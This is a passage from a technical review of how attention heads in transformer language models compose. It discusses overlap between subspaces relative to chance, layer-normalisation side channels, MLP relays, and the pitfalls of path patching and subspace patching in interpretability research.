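These tracing results show that one direction can be enough to determine where a head attends, but not that the two heads are orthogonal in every other direction. Franco and Crovella note that most earlier heads write at least something into each later head's query or key subspace. A typical pair with a narrow channel is therefore probably closer to the table's random-directions column than to its orthogonal-directions column.

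Evidence from larger models is less direct. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang et al., 2026) used singular vectors to describe what individual heads respond to in ten models with up to 32 billion parameters, but did not trace links between heads. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) found low-rank signals for the order in which characters and objects appear in a story, in models including Llama-3-70B-Instruct. These signals resemble the position signal in GPT-2 small, but the paper found them using singular vectors of the activations, not of head weights.

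### Whether singular vectors match the directions a model uses

Singular vectors are always orthogonal, so they cannot all match the directions a model uses when those directions are not orthogonal. Suppose a head reads (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) with equal strength. These directions are 53 degrees apart, and the head's singular vectors point along their sum and their difference, so neither matches a direction the head reads. If an earlier head writes only along (1, 0), the decomposition splits this single channel in two, with 80% of its squared length along the sum and 20% along the difference. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes singular vectors match the directions the model uses, and that they do not formally justify this assumption.

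Because of this, an analyst may fail to recognise a channel that is spread over several parts, but the exact condition for zero composition still holds. A head's singular vectors together span its whole subspace, so if every part scores zero, the heads do not compose, whichever directions the model uses.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, examine when the singular vectors of a head's QK matrix should match the model's features. They prove that if a head should attend only when one feature is present at the query position and another at the key position, training gives it a QK matrix of rank 1. Its singular vectors match the two features exactly if the model's features are spread evenly over all directions, and otherwise tilt away from directions that many features share. In a small trained model with features about as uneven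 as those in GPT-2, the average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75 (a cosine of 0.75 is an angle of about 41 degrees), so the match is useful but can be rough.

The true features of real models are unknown, so the researchers tested an indirect prediction. If singular vectors match features, a few terms of the singular value decomposition should account for most of a head's attention. In the indirect-object circuit of Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough by the end of training. This concentration disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, so a few large singular values cannot explain the concentration. In some heads the largest contributions came from the smallest singular values, which barely affect the composition score. Not every head showed the pattern clearly, and the test does not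 establish that each singular vector corresponds to one feature.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* avoids the restriction to orthogonal directions by learning the rank-one parts. The number of parts can exceed the matrix's rank, and training favours parts such that only a few are needed for any given text. In a four-layer language model, the learned parts of the attention layers typically spanned several heads. Some channels may therefore not belong to any single pair of heads, and splitting heads one at a time would show only fragments of those channels.

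An analyst can check for a shared direction without relying on either head's singular vectors by computing the smallest principal angle between the write and read subspaces. This angle is zero whenever the subspaces share a direction, no matter how their other 63 dimensions are arranged. The chance level matters here too, because two random 64-dimensional subspaces in GPT-2 small typically contain a pair of directions only 55 to 60 degrees apart.

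## How often heads in trained models overlap less than chance

In the seven trained models where every possible connection between heads has been measured so far, between 21% and 43% of the connections overlap significantly less than chance. Probably few of these are close to orthogonal, and a typical one probably has more than two thirds of the overlap expected by chance. It is still unknown why training lowers the overlap.

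### The two-layer model and its correction

Elhage and colleagues measured all three kinds of composition in a two-layer model without MLPs. Only K-composition stood out, and only from one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token. The second-layer heads that use its output are the model's induction heads. The researchers concluded that most heads take no part in substantive composition. These heads act much as they would in a one-layer model, where a head can only raise the probability of a token based on the current token and one earlier token. They speculated that a few induction heads were more useful than the simpler heads they displaced, but that heads relying on other kinds of composition would not have been.

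They also remarked that most heads compose much less than random matrices do. This was the first suggestion that training might push heads apart, but it accompanied a diagram that turned out to be wrong. Because of the software error described earlier, the K-composition scores measured the size of

(W_K,r^T W_O,w)(W_V,w^T W_Q,r)

instead of W_Q,r (W_K,r^T W_O,w) W_V,w^T. K-composition requires only that W_K,r^T W_O,w is large. The faulty version multiplies this by W_V,w^T W_Q,r, so the score is also small whenever the later head's query reads different directions from the earlier head's values.

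Induction needs both overlaps because a previous-token head copies a token's identity from one part of the stream to another, and the induction head's query reads that identity from the original part. The faulty score therefore highlighted induction and hid other composition. In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition overall. The main addition is a link from a second first-layer head to two of the induction heads.

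The correction does not revisit the comparison with random matrices, so that remark is weak evidence that heads in this model overlap less than chance. The finding that V-composition matters little is more secure, because Elhage and colleagues also tested it without using composition scores:

1. They ran the model and recorded every attention pattern.
2. They ran it again with those patterns fixed and withheld every head's output from the stream. Each head could then read only the embeddings, and they saved what it would have written.
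3. They ran it a third time, adding the saved outputs to the stream. The prediction now included what each head does alone, but nothing that passes through the values of two heads in turn.
4. They repeated the step with the newly saved outputs, which added the paths through two heads.

The paths through two heads improved the model's predictions only slightly. The attention patterns stayed fixed, so this result does not measure the effect of Q- or K-composition.

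### A census of seven models

Wang scored every pair of heads from different layers in seven models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. Each pair has a score for each of three kinds of composition, which makes about 4.1 million scores in total. Wang compared each score with the distribution for the same two heads under random rotation, and calls a pair super-coupled if its score is at least two standard deviations above chance and avoidant if it is at least two below. The table gives the percentage of pairs above and below chance, with the median z-score of each group in brackets.

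| Model | K, above / below | Q, above / below | V, above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55 (+16) / 34 (−8) | 61 (+18) / 27 (−7) | 25 (+15) / 65 (−10) |
| GPT-2 medium | 54 (+12) / 28 (−7) | 62 (+15) / 20 (−6) | 25 (+13) / 58 (−9) |
| GPT-2 large | 63 (+13) / 23 (−6) | 70 (+14) / 15 (−5) | 32 (+12) / 51 (−7) |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40 (+8) / 39 (−6) | 48 (+9) / 33 (−7) | 24 (+8) / 57 (−8) |
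| Pythia-160M | 50 (+7) / 27 (−7) | 65 (+9) / 16 (−5) | 21 (+9) / 63 (−10) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55 (+9) / 14 (−4) | 52 (+8) / 12 (−3) | 27 (+9) / 50 (−7) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 (+14) / 4 (−4) | 50 (+7) / 10 (−3) | 31 (+11) / 50 (−7) |

In each of these models, only a minority of pairs overlap by close to the chance amount. In Q- and K-composition, more pairs overlap above chance than below it, although the two groups are almost equal for K-composition in GPT-Neo-125M. In V-composition, at least half of all pairs are below chance in every model. These results therefore give the 2021 remark about random matrices some support for V-composition in these larger models, but not for Q- or K-composition.

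Avoidance is also less common in the larger models of each family. Between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large, the avoidant share falls from 34% to 23% for K and from 65% to 51% for V. In the Pythia models, the share for K falls more steeply, from 27% to 4%, while the share for V levels off at 50%. The census includes no models above 6.9 billion parameters, so it cannot show whether avoidance in Q- and K-composition nearly disappears in the much larger models now in use.

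Two features of the method affect how reliable these shares are. First, the pairs are not independent, because each head takes part in many of them. A first-layer head in GPT-2 small writes to the stream that 132 later heads read, so one unusual write subspace can make many pairs avoidant. Second, Wang's Q- and K-scores leave out the rotation from the rotary position embeddings that the Pythia models use, so strictly they describe a head attending to its own position. The V-scores do not have this problem.

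### Where the avoidant pairs are

Wang also mapped GPT-2 small layer by layer, subtracting the share of avoidant pairs from the share of super-coupled ones. The map pools the three kinds of composition, so a value near zero can mean either that most pairs overlap about as much as expected by chance or that the avoidant and super-coupled shares cancel out.

Super-coupling is most common where heads in layers 2 to 6 write to the next one to three layers. Avoidance is most common between heads in layers 7 to 11. Heads in layer 0 show both patterns, avoiding the heads in layers 1 to 7 but overlapping strongly with those in layers 10 and 11 and with the final matrix that produces the scores for the next token. Wang concludes that layer 0 writes for the end of the network.

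The same map includes the token and position embedding matrices. Heads in every layer read the token embeddings more than chance would predict. Heads in layers 1 and 2 also read the position embeddings more than chance would predict, while almost all other heads read them less. Below-chance overlap can therefore occur between a head and the input embeddings as well as between two heads.

### When avoidance appears during training

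Heads in untrained models overlap at the chance level, so training must produce both the super-coupled and the avoidant pairs in the census. To find out when these pairs appear, Wang repeated the census on saved versions of two Pythia models.

| Model and training step | K, % above / below | Q, % above / below | V, % above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, start | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
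| Step 1,000 | 61 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
| Step 4,000 | 48 / 17 | 66 / 8 | 22 / 45 |
| Step 16,000 | 58 / 22 | 71 / 15 | 25 / 56 |
| Step 143,000 (end) | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B, step 1,000 | 79 / 0 | 84 / 0 | 56 / 0 |
| Step 4,000 | 80 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 46 / 9 |
| Step 128,000 | 56 / 13 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Step 143,000 (end) | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |

During training, super-coupling appears before avoidance. By step 1,000, most Q- and K-pairs in both models overlap more than chance and almost none overlap less. Wang reports that avoidance emerges between steps 1,000 and 4,000, although 7% of V-pairs in Pythia-160M are already avoidant at step 1,000. In that model, avoidance in V-composition is largely in place by step 16,000.

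In Pythia-2.8B, most of the avoidance develops between steps 4,000 and 128,000. The timing is uncertain because the public files for step 16,000 contain the weights of the finished model. The share of V-pairs with overlap above chance fell from 56% at step 1,000 to 27% at the end of training, so many pairs must have lost overlap that they had gained early on. The avoidant V-pairs therefore cannot all have started at chance and drifted down.

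Scores in a much smaller model also fell after an early rise. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked K-composition between selected heads while training a two-layer model with about 3 million parameters and no MLPs. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to compose between steps 900 and 6,500. The researchers took this as a sign that the circuit starts to form before it measurably affects outputs or attention patterns. In later stages, the induction heads' scores with other first-layer heads dropped.

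This looks like the removal of connections the model does not use, but Hoogland and colleagues report the composition score without comparing it with chance. The scores for unused connections may have fallen back to the chance level rather than below it.

### How far below chance an avoidant pair is

A pair can be avoidant and still overlap a good deal. To convert a pair's z-score into an amount of overlap, we need to know what z-score exact orthogonality would give for that pair. Wang reports this only for heads 4.7 and 8.10 of GPT-2 small, where exact orthogonality is 36 standard deviations below chance. On that scale, the median z-score for avoidant K-pairs in this model, −8, is 8/36 of the way from chance to zero overlap, so about 78% of the chance-level squared overlap would remain. The composition score, which is the square root of the squared overlap, would fall only from 0.036 to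 0.032.

This calculation is an illustration, because the distance from chance to zero shrinks when heads rely on fewer directions. The next table shows how much it shrinks, using the variance formula given earlier. Every row except the one for heads 4.7 and 8.10 assumes that both heads use the stated number of directions equally.

| Directions each head uses | z-score of exact orthogonality | Overlap left at z = −2 | At z = −8 | At z = −10 |
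|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | −49 | 96% | 84% | 80% |
| Heads 4.7 and 8.10 | −36 | 94% | 78% | 72% |
| 22 | −16 | 88% | 50% | 38% |
| 11 | −8 | 75% | 0% | impossible |

A z-score of −8 could therefore describe two heads that have lost a sixth of their chance overlap or two that are exactly orthogonal. The census reports median z-scores without the corresponding distances to zero, so it is uncertain how much overlap avoidant pairs retain. If heads 4.7 and 8.10 are typical, most avoidant pairs in GPT-2 small still have at least 70% of the chance overlap. Anyone claiming that two heads are nearly orthogonal should report the remaining fraction of chance overlap along with the z-score.

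A second comparison by Wang also suggests that extreme avoidance is rare. It compares each pair with other trained pairs that have the same kind of composition and the same number of layers between them, rather than using random rotation. Wang identifies unusual scores using each group's median and a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot distort. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of the 28,512 scores are unusually high, and only 28 are unusually low by the corresponding threshold. Pythia-2.8B has 5,229 unusually low scores and Pythia-6.9B has 4,179. In all three models, almost all the unusually low scores are for V-composition.

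Some of this imbalance arises because a score can rise far above the median but cannot fall below zero. Most pairs that overlap less than chance are typical of their kind. In GPT-2 small, 65% of V-pairs do so, so a below-chance score for one V-pair is not evidence that training kept those two heads in particular apart.

### Overlap between heads in the same layer

Two other studies compared the subspaces of heads within one layer. These heads cannot compose with each other, but how they share the residual stream affects how easily later heads can avoid reading their output. If the heads in a layer write mostly to the same directions, the layer leaves other directions relatively empty, and a later head that reads from those directions will overlap less than chance with the whole layer.

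*Flag Varieties* (2026) measured the average overlap between head subspaces in each layer of GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B, as a fraction of complete overlap. Chance is 0.083 for GPT-2 small (5.33 out of 64) and about 0.031 for the wider Llama model. A randomly initialised GPT-2 small matched chance, but both trained models exceeded it in every layer, even though the residual stream of GPT-2 small has room for all 12 heads in a layer to be orthogonal.

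*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* analyzed reading and writing separately in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. It compared five of the six heads in one layer, all of which play at least some part in attending to the previous token, using the data-weighted similarity and random baseline described earlier.

The heads' read subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly less, and their write subspaces about as much or slightly more. The paper calls these effects very weak. It suggests that heads may read different subspaces because together they can take in more information than one head could. The read subspace of the head that attends most strongly to the previous token overlapped with those of two of the other heads about as much as chance predicts, and with the rest much less. The heads in the same layer that attend to the last punctuation mark or line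 break also read from fairly different subspaces, but they wrote to somewhat more similar ones than chance predicts.

These measurements compare read subspaces with each other and write subspaces with each other, so they cannot confirm that later heads read from directions that earlier heads don't write to. But if the write subspaces within a layer overlap heavily, they would leave more such directions available.

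### Possible explanations

Wang describes V-composition as actively suppressed, but leaves open why it has more avoidant pairs than super-coupled ones. The census shows that overlap falls during training, but not why.

Heads may overlap less than chance because this saves bandwidth. Any overlap lets part of an earlier head's output into a later head, whether or not it is useful there. At the chance level, a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small captures one twelfth of the squared length of each earlier head's output. Across the 132 earlier heads, this adds up to as much as 11 complete outputs, if all are equally large and unrelated. A model could reduce this interference by moving read subspaces away from directions that carry irrelevant signals. The order of events in training fits this account, since interference should matter more once many heads are writing useful information.

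There is some evidence that space in the residual stream is scarce enough for models to manage it. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution*, a post on LessWrong, reports that later heads in a four-layer model consistently remove what an earlier head wrote. The post measured how much each head's output directly changes the scores for the next token. The earlier head's effect was negatively correlated with the effect of the part of the later heads' output that depends on it through V-composition. A head can only erase a signal that it reads, so this clean-up requires overlap. The result supports the idea that space is scarce, but it doesn't show that models save space by having heads use subspaces that don't overlap.

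The differences between models do not fit a simple version of this explanation. The dimensions of all heads' write subspaces add up to 12 times the width of the stream in GPT-2 small, 36 times in GPT-2 large and 32 times in Pythia-6.9B. By this measure the larger models are more crowded, yet they have fewer avoidant pairs. A fair test would be to train models that differ only in the width of the stream and check whether the narrower ones develop more avoidance.

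A head can be useful even if no later head reads its output, because the final matrix reads the residual stream directly. Heads near the end of the model may write mainly in directions that affect the next-token prediction, while the heads after them read from other directions. This would explain why below-chance overlap is common in layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2 small. It is also consistent with the heads in layer 0, which overlap less than chance with the middle layers but strongly with the final matrix.

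The late heads fit this explanation less well. Wang found that some of them overlap the final matrix more than chance and others less. If later heads avoid late heads because the late heads write for the output, they should most avoid the ones that overlap most with the final matrix. Wang's map contains the scores needed to check this, but the paper does not report this comparison.

Under random rotation, a head is equally likely to use any direction. Trained heads share preferences for some directions, which can push many pairs below chance even if no two heads specifically avoid each other. Suppose that every head in GPT-2 small has half of its squared reading strength for values in the same 100 dimensions, perhaps those that hold the token embeddings, and that no head writes there. If the heads' subspaces are otherwise random, every V-pair has about 57% of the chance-level squared overlap.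 For a pair like heads 4.7 and 8.10, that is a z-score of about −15. The census would count every such pair as avoidant, although the heads had only divided the stream into a part for embeddings and a part for everything else.

Several results make this explanation plausible. Heads in every layer read the token embeddings more than chance predicts, and very few pairs of heads overlap unusually little compared with other pairs of the same kind. Wang also warns that the random-rotation baseline can exaggerate significance when a model uses directions unevenly, but this warning is about connections to the embedding and output matrices, which Wang handles separately for that reason. Yamagiwa and colleagues found departures from the random-subspace formula even for a combination of subspaces with no direct path between the heads. Untrained models match the baseline, but this shows only that the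 calculation is correct for weights with no preferred directions.

If this explanation is right, the low overlap is still real and still reduces how much of one head's output reaches another, but its cause would be a division of the stream that all heads share. A baseline weighted by real activations, like the one in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, could help separate the two possibilities if researchers applied it to earlier heads' write subspaces and later heads' read subspaces.

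Elhage and colleagues suggest that the benefits of most composition do not outweigh its drawbacks. This could explain why heads do not align, but it would leave their overlap near chance. Training would push overlap below chance only if the reduction was beneficial or a side effect of some other change. The baseline explanation currently has the most support for V-composition, where avoidance is widespread but few pairs stand out. For Q- and K-composition, where avoidant pairs are a minority alongside many super-coupled ones, the published results do not favour any of the three explanations.

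## Where overlap in the weights and actual influence come apart

Overlap in the weights measures only how strongly one head could directly influence another. An earlier head can influence a later one even if the relevant subspaces are exactly orthogonal, either by changing the divisor in layer normalisation or by acting through a component between them. The earlier head can also pass nothing to the later one on a given text, even when their weights overlap strongly. To find out which connections a model uses, researchers intervene while it runs, but one common type of intervention can make an unused connection look important.

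### Layer normalisation as a side channel

Wang writes what a component reads through layer normalisation as

W^T LN(x) = W̃^T x / σ(x) + W^T β

Here W̃ is the reading matrix with the fixed linear part of the normalisation merged into it, β is the learned shift, and σ(x) is the standard deviation of the stream's entries. If an earlier head adds a vector orthogonal to every column of W̃, W̃^T x stays the same, but σ(x) usually changes.

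A stream with two entries shows the effect. Suppose normalisation divides the vector by its length, as the common variant RMSNorm does up to a constant factor. A later head reads only the first entry, and the stream is (3, 0). Its length is 3, so the head reads 3/3 = 1. If an earlier head adds 4 to the second entry, the stream becomes (3, 4), which has length 5, and the later head reads 3/5 = 0.6. The earlier head has reduced what the later head reads by 40%, even though it writes to a subspace orthogonal to the one the later head reads from.

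One head's output is usually a small part of the residual stream. If it is a tenth as long as the rest of the stream and orthogonal to it, adding it increases the stream's length by only 0.5%. If it points in the same direction as the rest, the increase is 10%. An output orthogonal to a later head's read subspace can still point in nearly the same direction as the rest of the stream, because most of the stream lies outside that subspace.

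The side channel carries a single number per position, which limits what it can do. Rescaling a query multiplies all of its scores by the same factor, so attention becomes sharper or flatter but the highest-scoring position stays the same. Rescaling one key changes its position's score relative to the others, which can change where the head attends. Rescaling a value changes how much the head moves from the value's position.

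Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, worked out when several independent kinds of information can share a stream without interfering through the divisor. They treat the stream as a sum of parts, each in its own subspace, such as one for a token's position and one for its type. The divisor is the same for every combination of parts only if two conditions hold:

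- Each part always has the same length.
- The parts are orthogonal to one another.

Vectors of fixed length in a subspace form a sphere, so Menary and colleagues call this structure orthogonal spheres. In the two-entry example, the second entry changed from 0 to 4. If it were always either 4 or −4, the length would always be 5 and the later head would always read 0.6. Orthogonal subspaces alone therefore satisfy only one of the two conditions. Fixing the length also leaves less room in the stream, because each part loses one degree of freedom. For example, a five-dimensional stream has room for a sphere in three dimensions and a circle in the other two, but not for two spheres.

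To see how closely trained models follow this structure, Menary and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers. In the main model, 90% of the vectors that heads attended to had lengths within 20% of the median, so the total length was only roughly constant. They then added random noise to the lengths of queries, keys and values and looked for what they call circuit collapse, in which a head that attends almost entirely to one token switches to another. For example, if two tokens have scores of 80 and 76, the first gets about 98% of the attention. If noise shortens the first key by 6% and lengthens the second by 6%, the scores become 75.2 and 80.6, and the second token gets more than 99%.

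About 1% of concentrated attention patterns collapsed when the noise reached 11%. In two variants of the model, the same share collapsed at 7.5% and 5.5% noise. Overall accuracy was more sensitive, falling by about 10% when every layer had 1% noise at once, mostly through heads that spread their attention over several tokens. Menary and colleagues added this noise artificially and did not observe subspaces interfering in an unmodified model, so the experiment measures how vulnerable these models are to such interference but not how often it occurs.

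There is evidence from language models that the divisor has a measurable effect, though it concerns the normalisation before the output, not the one before a later head. It comes from research on self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate when researchers ablate a component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed this after ablating whole attention layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it for individual heads and showed that normalisation accounts for part of it. If no head or MLP comes after the ablated head, the score of the correct next token changes by

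(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

where S and S′ are the final divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head lowers the divisor so that S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, less than half of what the head contributed. A 2% change in the divisor matters this much because it rescales everything else in the stream as well.

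Rushing and Nanda examined head 11.2, in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most. Replacing the head's output with its output from another text lowered the LayerNorm divisor for 91% of these tokens, and setting the output to zero lowered it for all of them. Across many layers and models, the change in the divisor made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. They recommend holding the divisor fixed during an ablation, or at least not setting outputs to zero.

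Models can also work without LayerNorm's division. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed it from GPT-2 small with brief further training. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each divisor with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, because doing so all at once broke the model. Average loss on filtered test data rose by only 0.03 to 0.10, although the largest model failed badly on a few unusual texts in the unfiltered data.

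Baroni and colleagues also tested a standard method that estimates each head's direct effect on the next-token scores by treating the normalisation divisor as fixed. The average error was 49% of the average effect in the original GPT-2 small and zero in the version without normalisation. Without normalisation, orthogonal subspaces rule out any direct influence of one head on another. The result does not carry over exactly to the original model, because the extra training also changed the other weights.

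### Relays through MLPs and other heads

A component between two heads can read what the first wrote and pass it on in directions the second reads. Suppose the earlier head writes only along e1, the later head reads only e2, and a head between them reads e1 and writes e2. Then RW is zero, but RMW is not, where M is the middle head's OV matrix. The indirect-object circuit relies on inhibition heads to pass the position of the repeated name from the duplicate-token heads to the name movers in this way.

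A middle head can also pass on an earlier head's influence without copying that head's output. In the same circuit, the inhibition heads change where the name movers attend, and the name movers then write "Mary". A component that reads "Mary" from the residual stream therefore depends on the inhibition heads, even though they never wrote that name. Multiplying the heads' OV matrices would miss this influence, because it passes through the name movers' attention pattern.

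Most pairs of heads have many possible relays. In GPT-2 small, there are 36 other heads and 12,288 MLP neurons between a head in layer 1 and a head in layer 5. Even heads in neighbouring layers have an MLP with 3,072 neurons between them. In the Pythia models, the heads and the MLP in each layer read the stream at the same time, so heads in neighbouring layers have no component between them. Only the direct path and the divisor can connect them.

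Wang's results suggest that MLPs do pass information to heads, at least for induction. He gave a model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The model can predict the copy only by looking back at the first block, so he measured induction by how much the loss falls from the first block to the second, which he calls the induction gain. He then ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how much their write directions overlap with what the five induction heads read. Ablating the top 1,000 neurons (2.7% of the total) removed 19.5% of the induction gain, while ablating 1,000 random neurons from the same layers removed 0.1%. Ablating only the top 100 removed less than 1%, so this contribution is spread over many neurons.

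Many of the highest-ranked neurons are in layer 4, which also contains the previous-token head 4.11. In GPT-2, an MLP reads the residual stream after the heads in its layer have written to it, so these neurons could be relaying that head's output, but Wang did not test whether they read that output. He also found that neurons write less to the induction heads than to most other heads in the same layers, so relays through MLPs may matter more in general than they do for induction.

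Rushing and Nanda traced the first half of such a relay, from a head to individual neurons. Some neurons in the final MLP partly cancelled an earlier head's contribution to the next-token score, and cancelled less of it when the researchers ablated the head. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In Pythia-160M, the compensating neurons varied with the text, and none ranked in the top ten for more than 16% of the tokens examined. No fixed matrix product can describe a relay like this, because a neuron's response to one head depends on the rest of its input.

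Not every relay has a noticeable effect. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating one layer usually affected only a few later layers, and described the layers as relatively loosely coupled. But if ablating one head changes another, an analyst still has to rule out relays and the normalization divisor before concluding that the two heads' subspaces overlap.

### Open channels that carry nothing

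High overlap means that an earlier head could affect a later one, not that it does so on any particular text. The first limitation Wang lists for his census is that it covers "potential connectivity, not traffic". Even when overlap is high, the earlier head can fail to affect the later one for several reasons.

The earlier head may not write along the shared direction on a given input. A part of its OV matrix writes nothing if the residual stream has no component along that part's read direction. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives this as one reason a network does not use all its parameters on every input.

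For V-composition, the later head must also attend to the position where the earlier head wrote. If it gives that position 1% of its attention, only 1% of the value there enters its average, even if the two subspaces are identical. For K-composition, the query must have a component along the direction in which the earlier head changed the key. The earlier head may also change the keys without affecting attention, for example by adding the same vector to every key. All of a query's scores then shift equally, so the softmax leaves the attention weights unchanged.

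At least among neurons, those with overlapping weights tend to have correlated activations. In GPT-2 small, Wang found 2,066 pairs of neurons in which the earlier neuron's write direction and the later one's read direction had a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value. On ordinary text, the activations of such pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This correlation does not establish that the earlier neuron causes the later one to respond.

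### Path patching and automated searches

Path patching, which researchers used to trace the indirect-object circuit, tests a chosen connection, or edge, between two components. To test only the direct path, an analyst must hold every component between the two, including the MLPs, at its output on the normal text, so that none of them passes on the effect of the patch. The analyst must also decide whether to hold the layer-norm divisor fixed. If it can change, an edge between heads with orthogonal subspaces can still have a small effect.

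A patch may have no effect because the later head can't read what the earlier head writes. It may also have no effect because the earlier head wrote the same thing on both texts, the later head didn't attend to the relevant position, or a later part of the model compensated. Path patching is therefore better at showing that a connection matters for a task than at showing that two heads never compose.

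GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible edges between heads alone, counting queries, keys and values separately, so testing them all by hand is impractical. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated the search for the edges that matter to a task. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a simple procedure of this kind. The procedure starts with the whole model, goes through the components in a fixed order, and deletes each one if the model's behaviour stays acceptably close to the original without it. It repeats this until it can delete nothing more.

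Faster methods use gradients to estimate the importance of every edge at once, then keep the highest-ranked ones. Researchers partly choose how many to keep, so a circuit's size doesn't show what proportion of its edges a model uses in general. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tried circuits of 30 edges or more and took the smallest with a faithfulness of at least 85%. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's normal behaviour returns when researchers restore only the circuit's edges in a run on a contrasting text. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits that each contain 5% of a model's edges.

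The chosen edges do carry information about the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all of its random sets. But an edge that a search discards on one set of texts may be important on another. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, a GPT-2 circuit for the indirect-object task, found on sentences with two names, had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three names.

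A circuit with higher faithfulness can also perform worse on new data. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran automated methods many times on each task, compared circuits of equal size found by the same method, and found this result in some pairs. In one group of these pairs, where the test replaced the outputs outside the circuit with zeros, the circuit with higher faithfulness performed worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

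An automated circuit search can drop edges that carry a signal. Suppose two edges deliver the same information and either one is enough for the task. A search that deletes one edge at a time will remove whichever it tests first and keep the other. So a missing edge in an automatically found circuit is weak evidence that two heads do not compose.

### When patching a subspace misleads

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a test for which direction in an activation carries a signal can give the wrong answer. To test a direction v, researchers run the model on text B but replace the activation's component along v with its value from text A. The output can change as if the signal had come from A even when the model does not store the signal along v.

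The problem arises when v combines two directions that play different roles:

- A disconnected direction differs between the two texts, but no later component reads it.
- A dormant direction could change the output, but has the same value on both texts.

Patching along either direction alone doesn't change the output, but patching along their sum does, because it writes part of the difference along the disconnected direction into the dormant one.

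Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units and simply outputs its input x. The hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second plus the third. Only the third unit carries the signal. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5:

| Direction patched | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
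| First unit (disconnected) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit (dormant) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mixture of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The mixture works as well as the unit that really carries the signal, even though neither of its parts does anything by itself.

The same thing happens in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues studied the MLP in layer 8, between the inhibition heads and the name movers. Earlier analysis had found that this MLP contributes little to the indirect-object task. They searched its 3,072 hidden activations for the name-position signal using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the model's output as intended. The MLP's output matrix maps the hidden activations to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the hidden space's dimensions are disconnected from the MLP's output.

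| What they patched | Share of the preference for the correct name removed |
|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the MLP | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% |

A single direction appeared to carry almost half of the signal, but patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct name. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the researchers removed a part of it that no later component reads. They concluded that patching the direction had activated a normally dormant pathway.

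Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) report in *Whose Effect Is It?* that other researchers dispute this interpretation. They prove more generally that the effects of patching orthogonal parts of an activation add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts change the output in the opposite direction. In the three-unit network, the effects add up exactly. Patching the mixture raises the output by 4, patching the third unit also raises it by 4, and patching the remaining direction, the difference between the first two units, lowers it by 4, so patching everything raises it by 4.

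On this view, the mixture and the remaining direction both affect the output but normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues agree that this description is mathematically equivalent to theirs, but find it implausible that so many MLPs would contain pairs of signals that cancel perfectly. Under either description, a large effect from patching one direction does not by itself show that the model normally sends a signal through it.

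How researchers train the direction can make the problem worse. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS often selects directions with a larger effect than the whole activation, because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. In one example with Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. When they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole activation alongside the effect of patching any learned part of it.

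The same problem can make orthogonal heads look connected. In GPT-2 small, a later head's values don't depend on 704 of the stream's 768 dimensions. Suppose the earlier head writes only within those 704 dimensions, and an analyst trains a direction in the stream so that patching it changes the later head's values. The trained direction could combine one that the earlier head writes with one that the later head reads, so the patch would appear to carry a signal between them. Makelov and colleagues consider patches to the residual stream less prone to this problem when the target is the model's final output, but a single head reads far less of the stream than all later components together.

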